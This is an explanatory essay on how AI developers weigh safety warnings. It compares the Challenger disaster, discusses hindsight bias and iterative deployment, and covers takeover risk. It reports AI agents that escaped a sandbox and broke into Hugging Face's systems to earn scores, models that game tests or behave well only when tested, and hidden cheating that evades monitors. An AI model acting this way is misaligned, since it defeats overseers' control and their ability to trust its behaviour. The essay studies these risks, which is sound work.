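The best-studied example of an overruled warning comes from the launch of NASA's space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's booster rockets, advised delaying the launch until it was at least 53°F. They worried that cold would stop the rubber O-rings from sealing the joints between booster segments. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, managers at the firm overruled them under pressure from NASA. It was 36°F at liftoff. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds later, and all seven people aboard died.

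The sociologist Diane Vaughan chose the case as an example of misconduct. She expected to find managers who had knowingly broken the rules, but the documents in the National Archives showed that NASA had consistently followed its own procedures. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she called what had happened the *normalisation of deviance*. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on the loss of a second shuttle, sets out how it works:

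1. A part behaves in a way that the design does not allow. Hot gas was not supposed to erode the O-rings at all.
2. Engineers study the damage, conclude that the shuttle can tolerate it, and make a small fix.
3. The shuttle returns safely. Engineers now expect some erosion, and treat more of it as a sign that the part is behaving as predicted.
4. Slightly worse damage looks like a small step beyond what they have already accepted, so they accept that too.

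Each decision seemed sensible at the time, partly because the evidence was mixed, with several clean flights following a damaged one. After an unusually cold launch in January 1985, engineers found that gas had got past the first O-ring and reached the second. But they thought such cold was unlikely to return, so collecting temperature data remained a low priority. A year later, they had no test results to support their advice. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, recalled, "I had no data to quantify it." That night managers asked the engineers to prove that it was unsafe to fly, when normally they had to prove that it was safe.

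NASA's earlier successes were also weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster before Challenger's last flight, but by the rule of three, that record is compatible with a failure rate as high as 1 in 8. Flights in mild weather were little evidence that a launch on a freezing morning would be safe.

The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the Challenger accident, compared flying with known faults to Russian roulette. The Columbia board objected that someone playing Russian roulette knows they may be about to die, whereas NASA's managers thought they had a maintenance problem. When a fault clearly threatened the shuttle, NASA stopped flying, sometimes for months.

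The board found the same pattern in how NASA treated the insulating foam that fell off the fuel tank and fatally damaged Columbia in 2003. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) reports that Vaughan wrote most of the chapter of the board's report that describes this pattern, so the finding is not independent support for her theory.

### What the comparison explains about AI companies

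Vaughan's *System Effects* attributes the failure of NASA's safety reviews to "structural secrecy", meaning that the way an organisation divides up its work can hide how serious a problem is. Everyone at NASA knew about the O-rings, but senior reviewers relied on the project engineers' analysis, which was shortened at each level. Before Columbia was lost, engineers described their analysis of the foam strike as incomplete and uncertain, but those doubts disappeared when a manager condensed it into a spoken briefing.

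AI companies divide up their work, so a research finding can't stop a launch until someone has the job of turning it into a release check. OpenAI had researchers studying emotional reliance and the way models mirror their users, but it had not made their work part of the release process. The problem took a simpler form when a complaint about Bing from India reached someone who didn't recognise the product.

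Developers have also treated success under easy conditions as proof of safety under harder ones, much as NASA did with its launches in warmer weather. Microsoft released Tay after its earlier chatbot, XiaoIce, had done well with friendly users, and OpenAI released GPT-4o after it got a perfect score on short self-harm tests.

Facebook reversed the burden of proof in much the same way. Anna Stepanov's fix had to avoid a material loss of engagement, but the existing ranking did not have to pass an equivalent test for harm. By contrast, OpenAI's new rule on severe alerts puts the burden on staff to show that the alarm was false.

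The events at OpenAI between May and July 2026 are the closest match to the O-ring case. The Columbia board wrote that NASA's engineers "understood what was happening, but they never understood why". OpenAI similarly blocked the routes its agents had used without addressing why they had looked for a way out, and staff were used to alarms set off by hacking tests.

The comparison with NASA is weaker in two other ways. NASA came to accept O-ring erosion over years of flights, while OpenAI overruled its testers' doubts about the GPT-4o update in a single decision. NASA had also reviewed the O-rings repeatedly under strict rules, so another review of the same kind would probably have approved them again. OpenAI admits that its reviews of model behaviour were less formal than its reviews of other risks, so an added check could help more there than it would have at NASA.

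A chatbot update also comes close to Collingridge's ideal of a decision that is easy to undo, so a developer can reasonably release one on weaker evidence than a shuttle launch requires. But being able to undo a release quickly is of limited value if nobody notices a problem. NASA's engineers could inspect the boosters after a flight, whereas a developer cannot see most of the harm its chatbot does.

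Vaughan's research also gives anyone writing about AI companies a reason to be careful. After the official report on Challenger, she expected to find "amoral, calculating managers", and she changed her mind only after reading the original documents. Outsiders have no such archive for OpenAI or Microsoft, and a leaked remark that looks damning may have meant something different to the people who wrote it.

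### Pressure to release, 2023 to 2026

A company that delays a product when its rivals don't can lose customers immediately, while the harm that the delay would prevent is uncertain. Most of the public evidence of this pressure concerns OpenAI, but other developers may feel it just as strongly.

Some executives have openly defended early release. In February 2023, the month Bing Chat came out, Microsoft vice president Yusuf Mehdi said, "You can't build the perfect product in a lab," as quoted in NYU Stern's *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*. Few people would disagree, but it is more useful to ask which faults a company should have found before it involved the public.

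In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had rushed the safety tests for GPT-4o two months earlier. The article, reprinted in the Sun Journal, relies on three anonymous sources, who described a team under pressure to finish a new set of tests for catastrophic risks by a launch date that the company's leaders had set. One source said, "We basically failed at the process." The testers had one week, and OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began.

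OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of the testing team said a week had been enough, though "squeezed", and that the company was rethinking its approach. He had also agreed with executives that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version it had already tested. Such a plan makes a warning much easier to act on, and it counts against the idea that the tests were only for show.

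More time for those tests would probably not have prevented GPT-4o's best-known problems, because the tests covered dangers such as help with biological weapons, not flattery or emotional reliance.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers had six months with GPT-4 in 2023 but sometimes less than a week with newer models. One tester said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less". OpenAI responded to the report by pointing to its updated safety framework. Automated tests may explain part of the reduction, because a computer can grade thousands of answers overnight, but automation can't shorten a test that requires a person to use a chatbot for three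 months.

Six months later, when Turley declared his "Code Orange", he told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen", according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

The most specific evidence concerns the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees warned top executives months before the incidents, and that executives told them testing had to move as quickly as possible so the models would come out on time. Business Standard's article of the same title (2026) says the employees warned by email that the newest models were not being properly monitored during testing. OpenAI responded that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on the problems people report, according to an automated summary of the article in The Straits Times.

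If this account is right, it strengthens the case that OpenAI did not heed its warnings. The emails identified the monitoring that was missing in July and had reached people with the power to add it.

In October 2026, David Robinson, who says he led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned and said that the "time for trial and error is over" (Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026)). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that iterative deployment "guarantees periodic failures" and reports his view that these failures grow as systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

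Three other former employees say OpenAI fired them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI denies this and says they mishandled sensitive information. Outsiders can't yet tell who is right, but staff who believe the former employees may withhold future warnings even if OpenAI's account is true.

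Developers sometimes hold back a model despite pressure to release it. OpenAI did so with GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack had made the consequences of ignoring a warning much easier to imagine.

### How much of this is hindsight?

People who know how an event turned out tend to think they would have predicted it. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested this in a 1975 paper that a medical journal later reprinted (Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*). He gave students in Israel short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814, each with four possible outcomes. He didn't tell one group what had happened, and he told each of four other groups that a different outcome was the true one, so three of the four had false information. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been.

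In one version of the war experiment, students who didn't know the result put the chance of a British victory at 33.8%, while those who had read that the British won put it at 57.2%. Across all the events, reading that an outcome had happened raised its estimated probability by an average of 10.8 percentage points. It also changed which facts seemed important, and students who thought the British had won gave more weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution.

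Asking people to ignore the result hardly helped. In a second experiment, 80 students tried to answer as if they didn't know it, and the average effect was still 9.2 points. In a third, 94 students guessed how people who didn't know the result had answered, and the average effect was 8.7 points. Fischhoff also describes a study of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. When people in that study believed an event had happened, they later remembered giving it a higher probability than they had.

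Attempts to repeat the 1975 study have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures. Other research has found hindsight bias in many settings, so the bias is probably real, but the study's exact figures are less certain.

In Fischhoff's experiments, knowing an outcome roughly doubled the odds people gave it. If an impartial observer at the time would have seen a 20% chance that the testers' unease meant serious trouble, someone looking back might put it at about 33%. That would exaggerate the warning, but not enough to make a trivial one look strong. The distortion could be larger for a scandal that angers people than for an obscure war.

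Warnings are also hard to pick out from all the other information that arrives before a launch. Fischhoff quotes Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian who studied the attack on Pearl Harbor, as saying that it is much easier "after the event to sort the relevant from the irrelevant ...". Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before it released the GPT-4o update. It adds that odd behaviour is common in new models and that relying on impressions feels risky.

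Many warnings come to nothing, as OpenAI's about GPT-2 largely did in 2019. An example shows why the number of false alarms matters. Suppose testers review 100 updates, with these invented results:

| | Serious fault after release | No serious fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers objected | 8 | 22 | 30 |
| Testers did not object | 2 | 68 | 70 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Suppose testers object to 30 updates and the company releases them all. Eight of them fail, as do two updates the testers had not objected to. Someone who reads only about the ten failures will find that testers had objected to eight of them, and may conclude that the company ignored excellent advice. The company also sees the 22 objections that were false alarms. The advice may still be worth taking if a delay would reveal the fault. If each delay does one unit of damage and each bad release does ten, postponing all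 30 updates would do 30 units of damage and prevent 80.

The GPT-4o verdict passes this test fairly well, because OpenAI discussed the testers' doubts before the launch and could have delayed without losing much. The Facebook verdict is stronger, since the company's memos described harm that was already happening. OpenAI's staff had traced their agents' message board before the July attack, so they did not need hindsight to see it. The Bing verdict is the weakest of the four, because one odd complaint on a support forum seems striking mainly because the same insults later appeared in newspapers.

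Hindsight can also make a test look more obvious than it was, because it is easy to describe the test that would have found a fault once the fault is well known. This may partly explain why none of the twelve cases in the table was simply *unobtainable*. The label *not sought* is most reliable where someone had already built or proposed the test, as Anthropic had for sycophancy and Weizenbaum had for ELIZA, and less reliable for Google's question about eating rocks.

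### The warnings that worked

Harms that a developer prevents before release rarely lead to a public apology, a lawsuit or a newspaper investigation. A history built from those sources will therefore overstate how often companies ignored warnings. If companies acted on 95 warnings out of 100 and each of the other five ended in scandal, someone who studied only the scandals would find only warnings that companies had ignored.

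A few cases in which a company acted on a warning are public because the company chose to describe them. Anthropic, for example, threw away three days of a model's training after it saw signs of cheating. But companies have an interest in publicising their caution, so adding these cases to the known failures doesn't give a fair total. The selection also makes it hard to test explanations. The GPT-4o case fits the theory that companies give more weight to numbers than to testers' impressions, but testers may often win such arguments without anyone outside the company finding out.

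A fair count would need a log of every proposed release, including those that the developer cancelled. For each one, the log should record:

- every objection, who raised it, and how likely that person thought serious harm was
- the evidence on both sides, and whether it took the form of numbers
- who made the decision, what they had seen, and why they decided as they did
- what happened over a fixed period afterwards, judged by people who had not seen the objections

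Staff would have to write the first three entries before the release, so that knowing the result could not bias what they wrote. Researchers could then fill in all four cells of the table above with real numbers and check whether managers heed numerical warnings more often than equally accurate verbal ones.

It would still be hard to judge whether a heeded warning was right, because nobody sees what the cancelled version would have done. Developers could estimate this for some faults by running old conversations through that version. The log could also be unreliable, because employees may write less candidly if they expect a court to read it, and a company that controls the log can leave things out. An outside body that received each entry before the launch and kept it confidential for some years would reduce both problems. Someone would also have to analyse the entries. Seventeen years after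 Challenger, NASA still had no systematic way of tracking trends in its safety problems, and the Columbia board was surprised by how long the agency took to produce the data.

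## What release can and cannot teach about catastrophic risk

The failures described so far hurt some people, and developers could usually fix at least part of the fault. Some researchers also fear a disaster that nobody could fix, such as AI systems permanently taking control away from people. Since 2023, several of the best-known of these researchers have changed their minds about how close that danger is or how to prepare for it, mostly for reasons other than harm to users.

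### What moved the researchers

Researchers can learn about catastrophic risk from users' experience, which requires a release, but they can also learn about it without one, from discovering what a system can do or from arguments about systems that nobody has built yet.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's language models, left Google in spring 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the New York Times that May that he used to think machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away", and added, "Obviously, I no longer think that." The same week, he told MIT Technology Review that he suspected GPT-4 had a better way of learning than the brain, because it had perhaps one trillion connections at most, compared with the brain's 100 trillion or so, yet knew far more than any one person. Identical copies of a model can also share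 whatever each learns, which brains can't do.

Hinton was also struck that PaLM, a Google language model, could explain why a joke was funny. He worked at Google, so he could see this before the public could use PaLM. The release of Microsoft's Bing Chat worried him because it threatened Google's search business. Until then he had considered Google a "proper steward" of the technology, but he now feared a race that neither company could stop.

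Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. In April he wrote on his blog that progress had accelerated unexpectedly and that he "probably would not have signed such a letter a year ago". In July he told a US Senate committee that human-level AI, once thought to be decades or even centuries away, might now arrive within years.

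Bengio had known the arguments about catastrophic risk since at least 2019, when he took part in an online debate about whether a machine with a harmless goal would resist being switched off, because it could not achieve the goal once it was off. The argument had not changed by 2023, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made such a machine seem much nearer. Unlike Hinton, Bengio did not work at a company with its own large language model, so he needed the releases to see what the models could do.

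Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio. He saw the same chatbots they did, but in June 2023, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he told the BBC that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous". In October 2024 he told the Wall Street Journal that they were "complete B.S." He argued that language models understand the physical world too poorly to lead to human-level intelligence, and that intelligence alone would not make a machine want to dominate, because people's desire to do so comes from evolution.

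Later models have weakened LeCun's argument about capability. In January 2022 he predicted on Lex Fridman's podcast that no model trained only on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, ChatGPT could answer such questions. His argument about motives is harder to test, because a more capable model does not refute it. The usual reply is that an agent could seek power as a means to some other goal, without any wish to dominate.

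Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, became more supportive of early release. When he founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, he said it would release nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, "I now place more importance on AI being deployed incrementally and in advance." He reasoned that people find it hard to imagine systems that don't exist, so they need to see them. He expected AI companies to become much more "paranoid" about safety once their systems felt powerful.

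Sutskever cited no incident or new evidence from users. His company has raised billions of dollars and has nothing to sell, so it also has a commercial reason to favour gradual release, though that doesn't make his argument wrong.

### Was Christiano's warning a change?

Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI and helped invent the method of training models on human feedback. Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

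Paul Christiano was already concerned about catastrophic risk from AI. Filan (2021) had interviewed him about how AI could threaten humanity's existence, and in May 2023 Bove (2023) reported in Fortune that he was warning of a "full-blown A.I. takeover scenario". He had also published estimates of the risk. Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) lists his estimate alongside other people's, and *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* reproduces a more detailed set from the same year. He gave newer figures in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), when he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, and in *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026).

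| Date | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | 10% to 20% risk from AI |
| 2023 | 22% chance of AI takeover; 46% chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building powerful AI |
| 9 September 2026 | 4% risk of catastrophic loss of control within one year, 15% within three |
| 16 November 2026 | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" of takeover within one year |

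The 2023 figures depend on when powerful AI arrives, while the 2026 figures cover fixed periods. If Christiano still put the eventual chance of takeover at 22%, about two thirds of it would now fall within three years (15 ÷ 22). He may also have raised the total, but a change in timing alone would explain the numbers. There may also have been no increase between September and November, since 4% is closer to 10% than to 1% in terms of ratios.

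Christiano did change his mind about the date. In September he wrote "I now believe" that there was a meaningful risk of losing control "in the very near term". He gave two reasons for the change, the recent growth in capabilities and the continued difficulty of alignment, and he supported them with a longer argument:

1. AI systems may soon be able to do all the work of AI researchers. OpenAI had predicted that this could be possible within 18 months, and Christiano thought it might take anywhere from several months to several years.
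2. Better methods would then produce better automated researchers, who would find still better methods. Six months of this could bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.
3. Developers train agents by reinforcement learning to get as much reward as they can. This could lead an agent to undermine human control and hide what it has done.
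4. People would permanently lose control of a superintelligence trained in this way, and most of them could die.

The incidents of 2026 are relevant to step 3. Christiano wrote that they suggest the danger is "not just a theoretical possibility". The incidents involved agents that developers were testing, so even this evidence did not come from ordinary users. The rest of the case depends on capability and argument, and he acknowledges that the evidence about the strength of the feedback in step 2 is very uncertain.

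In the interview with Patel, Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz summarises Christiano's view as a 50% chance of disaster if developers go as fast as they can. If that 50% applies once superintelligence exists, the two figures imply a risk of disaster of about 17% within a year. Christiano did tell Patel that the risk would be significantly more than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed.

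He also warned that the numbers only express his beliefs and don't come from a precise model. The date is probably the weakest part. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) highlights a lesson from Jack Clark's essay on GPT-2, that someone can correctly predict what will happen and still be unlikely to get the timing right.

### The case for iterative deployment

In March 2025, OpenAI published *How we think about safety and alignment*, its fullest argument for learning from release. In it, the company says it used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive at a single moment, when AI systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. On that view, developers could practise for that moment only by treating weak systems with far more caution than they seemed to need. OpenAI now thinks the first AGI will be one point in a series of increasingly useful systems,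 and that developers can therefore make the next system safe by learning from the current one.

OpenAI gives three reasons for releasing models gradually. It wants to give society time to adapt, because schools, courts and companies can adjust more easily to several small changes than to one huge one. It also doubts that a laboratory can predict everything from theory, so it wants to "draw on the collective insight of everyone involved". And it expects real use to reveal threats that can guide safety research for the next generation of models. This makes sense only if the failures of a weak system resemble those of a strong one, so that small failures give warning of large ones.

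The earlier cases support the first two strands fairly well. OpenAI did not foresee how much medical spam GPT-3 would attract, and Google did not think to test the question of how many rocks to eat. Readers learned to distrust certain habits of AI writing, and this led some propagandists to edit their text. OpenAI also wrote that when its long-running model escaped from a sandbox, this "reinforced the value of iterative deployment".

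The third strand is much harder to check. Flattery in one chatbot is some evidence that a later one could flatter users more, but it does not show whether a far more capable system would try to escape human control. OpenAI wrote that what it learns from earlier models is "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz called OpenAI's post a strong document given its assumptions, but strongly disagreed with several of them. Continuity is an important one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the danger from the company's own models, lists as a limitation of its case that capabilities and behaviour "might change suddenly with scale".

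Progress could also be continuous but too fast for developers to learn from each release. If six months brought as much progress in algorithms as the past decade, a three-month study of users would cover about five years of progress at the old pace. By the time developers understood one model's effects, people might be using a model several generations newer.

### Brundage's objection about GPT-2

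OpenAI used GPT-2 as its example of the old approach, in which a developer treats a weak model with "outsized caution". Miles Brundage, who worked on that release and later led OpenAI's policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. He argued that the release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, because OpenAI had released the model in stages and shared what it learned at each stage.

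OpenAI's posts from the time mostly support him. In August 2019, six months into the release, OpenAI published a list of lessons. More than five groups had told it they had replicated GPT-2, and two other teams had adopted staged release for their own models. This is the kind of learning OpenAI praised in 2025. The company's later description is accurate for February 2019, when it withheld the full model, but misleading for the nine-month release as a whole.

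Brundage was more concerned about the burden of proof. According to Fortune, he argued that the post subtly tips OpenAI towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. If people remember GPT-2 as an example of needless caution, it will be harder to argue for caution next time. And a developer that must see harm before it acts will be too late to prevent a catastrophe.

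In the same post, OpenAI wrote that the best time to act is "before risks fully materialize" and that it aims to prepare safeguards for risks that are not yet causing harm. The post therefore does not set the standard of proof that Brundage feared. OpenAI's conduct supports his concern more than the post does, since its staff let a hacking test continue in June 2026 after finding the agents' message board.

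### Harm that nobody can undo

Learning from a mistake helps only if someone can still act on the lesson. OpenAI could restore an older version of GPT-4o, and Facebook could change how it ranked posts. But people could not retrain a superintelligence that had already taken control, so its developer would have to prevent that failure the first time.

A record of releases without a catastrophe is weak evidence that the risk is low. By the rule of three, 30 such releases would still be compatible with a 10% chance of a catastrophe at each one, assuming the models were equally dangerous. If models become more capable each time, the early releases are even weaker evidence about the latest. Human extinction would leave nobody to record it, so anyone who checks the record will find that it hasn't happened, however likely it was.

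OpenAI accepts that some models may become too risky for ordinary release. It proposes testing them in secure settings, limiting them to trusted users, or releasing only what they produce. A company could sell a drug designed by a model without letting outsiders use the model itself. These measures make sense for dangers that begin with public access.

Release teaches developers less about dangers that begin inside the company. In its *Risk Report*, Anthropic considers catastrophic harm less likely to come from outside use of its models than from internal use. Christiano fears a runaway improvement in AI research, which would also start with internal use. Customers might see nothing wrong until it was well under way, and delaying the public release would not stop it.

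The answer also depends on the developer keeping its promise to hold back. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reprints a critic's complaint that Anthropic's latest safety policy had dropped the company's commitment to slow or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risks were under control. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. A company may have good reasons to want flexibility, but outsiders can be less sure that it will stop when a model becomes too dangerous to learn from by trial and error.

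### A clean record from weak models

In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. It claimed that its models were unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, and that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely. Anthropic based the second claim partly on its experience with earlier models, and iterative deployment relies on the same kind of inference.

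The evaluator METR reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low as of July 2026. But they thought this was mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

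The reason a developer changes its mind about risk matters. For example, suppose a catastrophe requires a model to be capable of causing it, to try, and to get past the safeguards. The risk is then the product of the three probabilities.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the current model is capable enough | 0.1% | 50% |
| Chance that a capable model would try | 20% | 1% |
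| Chance that the safeguards would fail | 50% | 2% |
| Risk from the current model | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Risk from a later model that is certainly capable enough | 10% | 0.02% |

Today both developers have a risk of 1 in 10,000 and almost certainly a clean record. If their next models are fully capable and nothing else changes, developer A's risk rises a thousandfold and developer B's only doubles. Neither developer could tell from its record whether it was A or B. To find out, it would have to test its safeguards separately, for instance by having skilled people play a hostile model and try to get past them.

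Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples left out of the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during that process. Their judgement that capability explains the low risk is an informed opinion based on Anthropic's own evidence rather than on a new experiment.

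METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November 2026. It again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, this time for the models of 15 July, but it thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated AI research. Such a threshold is supposed to show when experience with weaker models is becoming a poor guide, so a developer that doesn't notice its models have crossed it may keep trusting that experience for too long.

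Good behaviour in tests cannot fully make up for what developers are unable to learn about catastrophic risk from release. METR (2026), in a March review of an earlier Anthropic report, cautioned that clean results on alignment tests might mean less because models can tell when someone is testing them. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is hard to tell whether training has made models safer or only taught them to game the tests, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system would try to take control.

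Some people inside the companies have a similar view. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic who posts as evhub (2025), wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that most current language models were "pretty well aligned", but he remained very worried about future ones. He already expected chatbots to behave well, so a year of good behavior from them would not have reassured him much.

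### Use that spreads faster than correction

A developer needs time to notice a fault, find its cause and repair it, and meanwhile more people start using the system. If the number of users doubles every month and the repair takes four months, 16 times as many people will be using the faulty version by the end. Some kinds of harm reach more people than the system does, as when one romance scammer uses a chatbot to write to hundreds of people.

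Staged release is a good reply when the developer controls access. But rivals may not wait. Several groups had replicated GPT-2 before OpenAI fully released it. A developer can also lose some control over the pace of release if its model is stolen. Christiano told Patel that very powerful models, or the techniques for building them, might leak or be stolen while a company delayed release for safety. He wants developers to pause work on better algorithms until they have improved their security.

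### When release is informative

A developer can learn about a danger by releasing a system only if the failures are frequent enough to see, visible to someone who will report them, attributable to a cause the developer can change, and recoverable.

Developers can still learn about rare failures if near misses are common. In an October 2026 reply that Mowshowitz reprints, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had seen and blocked potential attempts to use its models for biological weapons. The company could learn from these that some people might be trying, without waiting for an attack. But it could learn only about the people its safeguards caught.

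Incidents are often hard to notice, even when a company holds every record. Anthropic missed its January 2026 break-in when it first searched its records, and found it in August only because staff were gathering transcripts for METR.

Attribution fails when many causes could have produced the same harm, as when a ChatGPT user becomes psychotic. A developer that can't tell whether its model contributed doesn't know what to repair. Recovery here means that people can still use the lesson after the harm. A patient who relies on a fake cure may never recover, but the developer can still protect the next patient.

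The table applies these conditions to the medical spam that customers wrote with GPT-3, and to the takeover that Christiano fears.

| Condition | Medical spam written with GPT-3 | AI takeover after AI research becomes automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent enough to see | Yes. OpenAI stopped hundreds of misusers of all kinds in two years | No. It could happen only once |
| Visible | Mostly. The text passed through OpenAI's servers | Doubtful. A capable system might hide its actions |
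| Attributable | Partly. OpenAI could trace text to an account, but not an injury to a text | Possibly, but too late to matter |
| Recoverable | For society, yes. OpenAI could close the account and improve its filters | No |

Release was a reasonable way to learn how common spam was, but it cannot provide the decisive observation about an AI takeover. Developers have to rely on smaller failures that might lead up to one.

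The attack on Hugging Face was such a failure. Outside investigators could work out the agents' motives from the written records they left, and the companies could repair the damage. The attack showed that models trained to earn high scores would sometimes break into another company's systems to get them, but not that a superintelligence would try to overthrow a government. To conclude that, Christiano also needs his argument about reinforcement learning and rapid progress. Someone who shares LeCun's view of machine motives could accept every fact about the attack and still reject that argument.

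Fixing small failures can also remove the warning signs of a danger that remains. Suppose a model cheats 100 times, 80 times in ways that its monitors detect and 20 times in ways that they miss. The developer then trains it until the visible cheating falls by 90%, from 80 cases to 8, but the hidden cheating does not change. The developer will see a 90% improvement, although total cheating has fallen by only 72%, and 20 of the remaining 28 cases will be hidden.
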